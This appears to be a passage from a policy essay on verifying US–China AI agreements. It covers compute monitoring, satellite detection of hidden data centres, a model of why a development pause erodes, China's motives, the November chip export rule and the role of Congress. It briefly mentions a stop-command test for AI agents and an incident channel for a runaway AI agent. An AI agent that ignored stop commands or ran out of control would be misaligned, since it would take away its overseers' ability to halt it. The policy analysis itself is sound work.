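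Random checks can catch rare cheating. If an operator falsified a fraction *p* of its records, the chance that *k* checks would find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding one, and 300 checks would have a 26 percent chance.

Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would only make it hard to send the results of secret work out of the building by cable. It would not stop the work itself, and guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the results out on a disk.

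Human inspectors could start work before new verification technology is developed. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access to data centres can often substitute for that technology. Relying on inspectors replaces an engineering problem with a political one, because an inspector who sees enough to spot a forbidden training run may also learn how the company trains its models.

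### Finding the hidden ones

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider hidden data centres the part of verification most likely to fail. Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site that size needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd beside a fairly small building. But a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one study, whose software found every site above that size and missed all four below it.

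If each H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40 percent of its maximum, a site with 10,000 chips would take around 290 days to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations, and one with 100,000 would take 29 days. A site that could quickly break a rule set at that threshold would therefore be large enough for satellites to find, unless someone disguised it. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the seabed as a possible hiding place, though it is unclear whether anyone could run a site there large enough to train a frontier model.

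Sales records help too. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million untraced, which would still be enough for a hundred hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

McGuire's description, "impossible to verify", is therefore too strong for published frameworks and tests of released models. It is nearly true today for a secret training run, especially since better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model.

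### Why a pause gets harder to police

A pause in frontier development would be the hardest agreement to verify. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Pausing benefits both by lowering the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development, but either could gain an advantage by restarting in secret. The pause can hold only while the monitoring needed to deter a restart costs no more than either country gains from pausing.

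Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret restart succeeds faster the later it begins. A follower that started cheating on the first day would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. If it started after two years, it would need less than six months, which leaves the leader less time to discover the cheating and respond. In the example, monitoring becomes too expensive after about 19 months. Halving its cost would extend the pause to almost 32 months, while doubling it would rule out a pause from the start.

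These figures illustrate a mechanism and do not predict how long a real pause would last. The model also leaves out the security risk of letting a rival inspect a country's data centres. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that a pause should limit the supply of new chips as well as their use. Smaller commitments are easier to keep because a country gains little by cheating on them. If it secretly ignored the stop-command test, for example, its own agents would not stop when told to.

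### Does Beijing want safety or chips?

McGuire doubts that China would negotiate honestly even if verification worked. In his view, China's first priority is catching up with the United States, and it is close enough, at about eight months behind, to believe that it can. He expects it to reject any limit that would preserve the American lead and to use safety talks to seek American technology. He cites China's complaints in Geneva about chip controls, its long refusal to accept substantive arms control, and Chinese strategists who believe that concessions in arms control talks weakened the Soviet Union.

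McGuire still accepts that an AI-designed biological weapon could be catastrophic for both countries and that the danger will eventually require cooperation. He would limit talks to safety while tightening export controls to widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He thinks Beijing would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on both sides, and would comply because superior American models would help Washington detect cheating.

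That last step is hard to reconcile with his claim that agreements are impossible to verify. If better models would make cheating detectable, verification is a matter of degree, and some may be possible now. Geneva is also weak evidence, since it was a single meeting two and a half years ago. McGuire's point about incentives is stronger, because a country that is behind has reason to resist a freeze, whatever its diplomats say about safety.

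Supporters of limited exchanges are mostly asking for less than what he rejects. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wanted a dialogue that built common understanding without negotiating specific outcomes. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the "low-hanging fruit" was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Singer concedes that there will never be a good time for such diplomacy but considers 2026 much better than 2024.

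None of this requires the two countries to trust each other. If China sends the internet addresses of a runaway AI agent, American technicians can block them without knowing why China shared them. If it sends a useless test design, they can discard it.

Chinese officials and scholars have expressed interest. "We have both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good," Xi said at the White House in September, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Tech Times (2026) reports that Hai Zhao, of the state-affiliated Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, warned that an AI arms race would hurt "all humanity" as well as the two rivals, and called for a global treaty on military AI. But China can talk about responsibility without committing to anything. The Straits Times notes that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously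 while objecting to measures that could stop it from catching up, which is roughly what McGuire would predict.

Chinese purchases of American chips complicate his account. By May 2026, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, but none had received a delivery, according to Tech Times, and Beijing seemed to be discouraging the purchases. In November, Bessent still spoke of a "paucity" of Chinese orders, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If Beijing wanted American chips above all, it would presumably have let its companies buy these. But it may be holding out for better chips or protecting its own chipmakers, and Washington's demand for a quarter of the sales revenue may also have deterred purchases.

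Future talks should provide better evidence.

| What to watch | Would support McGuire | Would support limited exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese delegation | Only diplomats and trade officials | Technical staff with authority to agree on tests |
| Chips | Every safety item depends on chip concessions | Safety work continues after new chip controls |
| Incidents | China reports only what is already public | China reports one that nobody else had noticed |
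| Chinese rules | The standard on agent safety omits loss of control | The standard includes an agreed test |

An incident report that China had no need to make would be the most convincing sign, because it would embarrass Beijing and would not help it get chips. Beijing can judge Washington by the same signs. So far, the Treasury has led the American side, and the president told Asian leaders in November that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, CNA reports.

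### The chip rule of 16 November

On the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they cannot buy. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese companies computing power above a set limit. That limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials will decide on licences case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban, as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

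The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed it, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Bessent, He Lifeng's counterpart in the AI dialogue, therefore heads a department that is also tightening the export controls Beijing most resents. This could make a bargain easier, because Bessent knows what he can offer, but it also makes it harder for him to keep AI safety separate from export controls.

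The rule also gives Washington a form of verification. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes how exporters must obtain records of how data centres check their customers, including for Chinese ownership or control. These records could reveal Chinese use of foreign data centres at less than a tenth of the scale that satellites can reliably detect. Beijing gets no similar information about American companies. Washington would lose some of its information if Chinese developers moved their work to Chinese chips at home.

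Chip exports could support an agreement if they came with inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace blanket bans on selling to a country. For example, the United States might license chips for a Chinese data centre that accepted monitoring devices, and stop further sales if the operator broke the rules. China would gain computing power, and the United States would learn what the chips were being used to train. But this arrangement depends on monitoring devices that nobody has yet proved in use.

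It would also reduce Washington's safety margin. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Beijing might see the inspections as another way to hold China back. The stop-command test and the incident channel do not require exported chips, so the governments can keep both out of this argument, but they could not keep a pause out of it.

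China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" with the rule and threatened countermeasures. Xi still met Trump two days later and called for more coordination on AI safety, which is modest evidence that Beijing can keep AI safety separate from its dispute over the rule. But Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that safety talks have probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, partly because Chinese officials no longer know whom in Washington they can talk to.

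### What the new Congress can change

The Democratic majorities that take over in January could sharpen the rivalry. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) lists bills that would extend export controls to remote access, let Congress review chip licences, track chips after sale and press allies to match American restrictions. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that one of them, the MATCH Act, would probably cross a red line for Beijing because it restricts sales of chipmaking equipment. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any of these bills that haven't become law when the current Congress ends in early January.

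Chip tracking would help verification most because it would reduce the number of chips that nobody can locate, but it would not cover chips that China makes for itself.

Congress also controls the money for testing. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, the Spanish edition of their essay on the incident channel, Lee and Hedlin compare CAISI's $15 million a year with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Congress could close that gap or forbid CAISI to spend anything on work with China. Since 2011, spending laws have similarly restricted NASA's direct cooperation with Chinese agencies. Such laws normally need Trump's signature, but committees could hold hearings without it and ask Bessent in public what he has offered.

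Congress cannot conduct the talks or make Trump send an incident notice. He can agree to the channel or a common test without a vote, though his successor could drop either. A formal treaty would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. Letting Chinese inspectors into private American data centres would almost certainly also require a new law. Congress passed a similar law in 1998 to let international inspectors into American chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.
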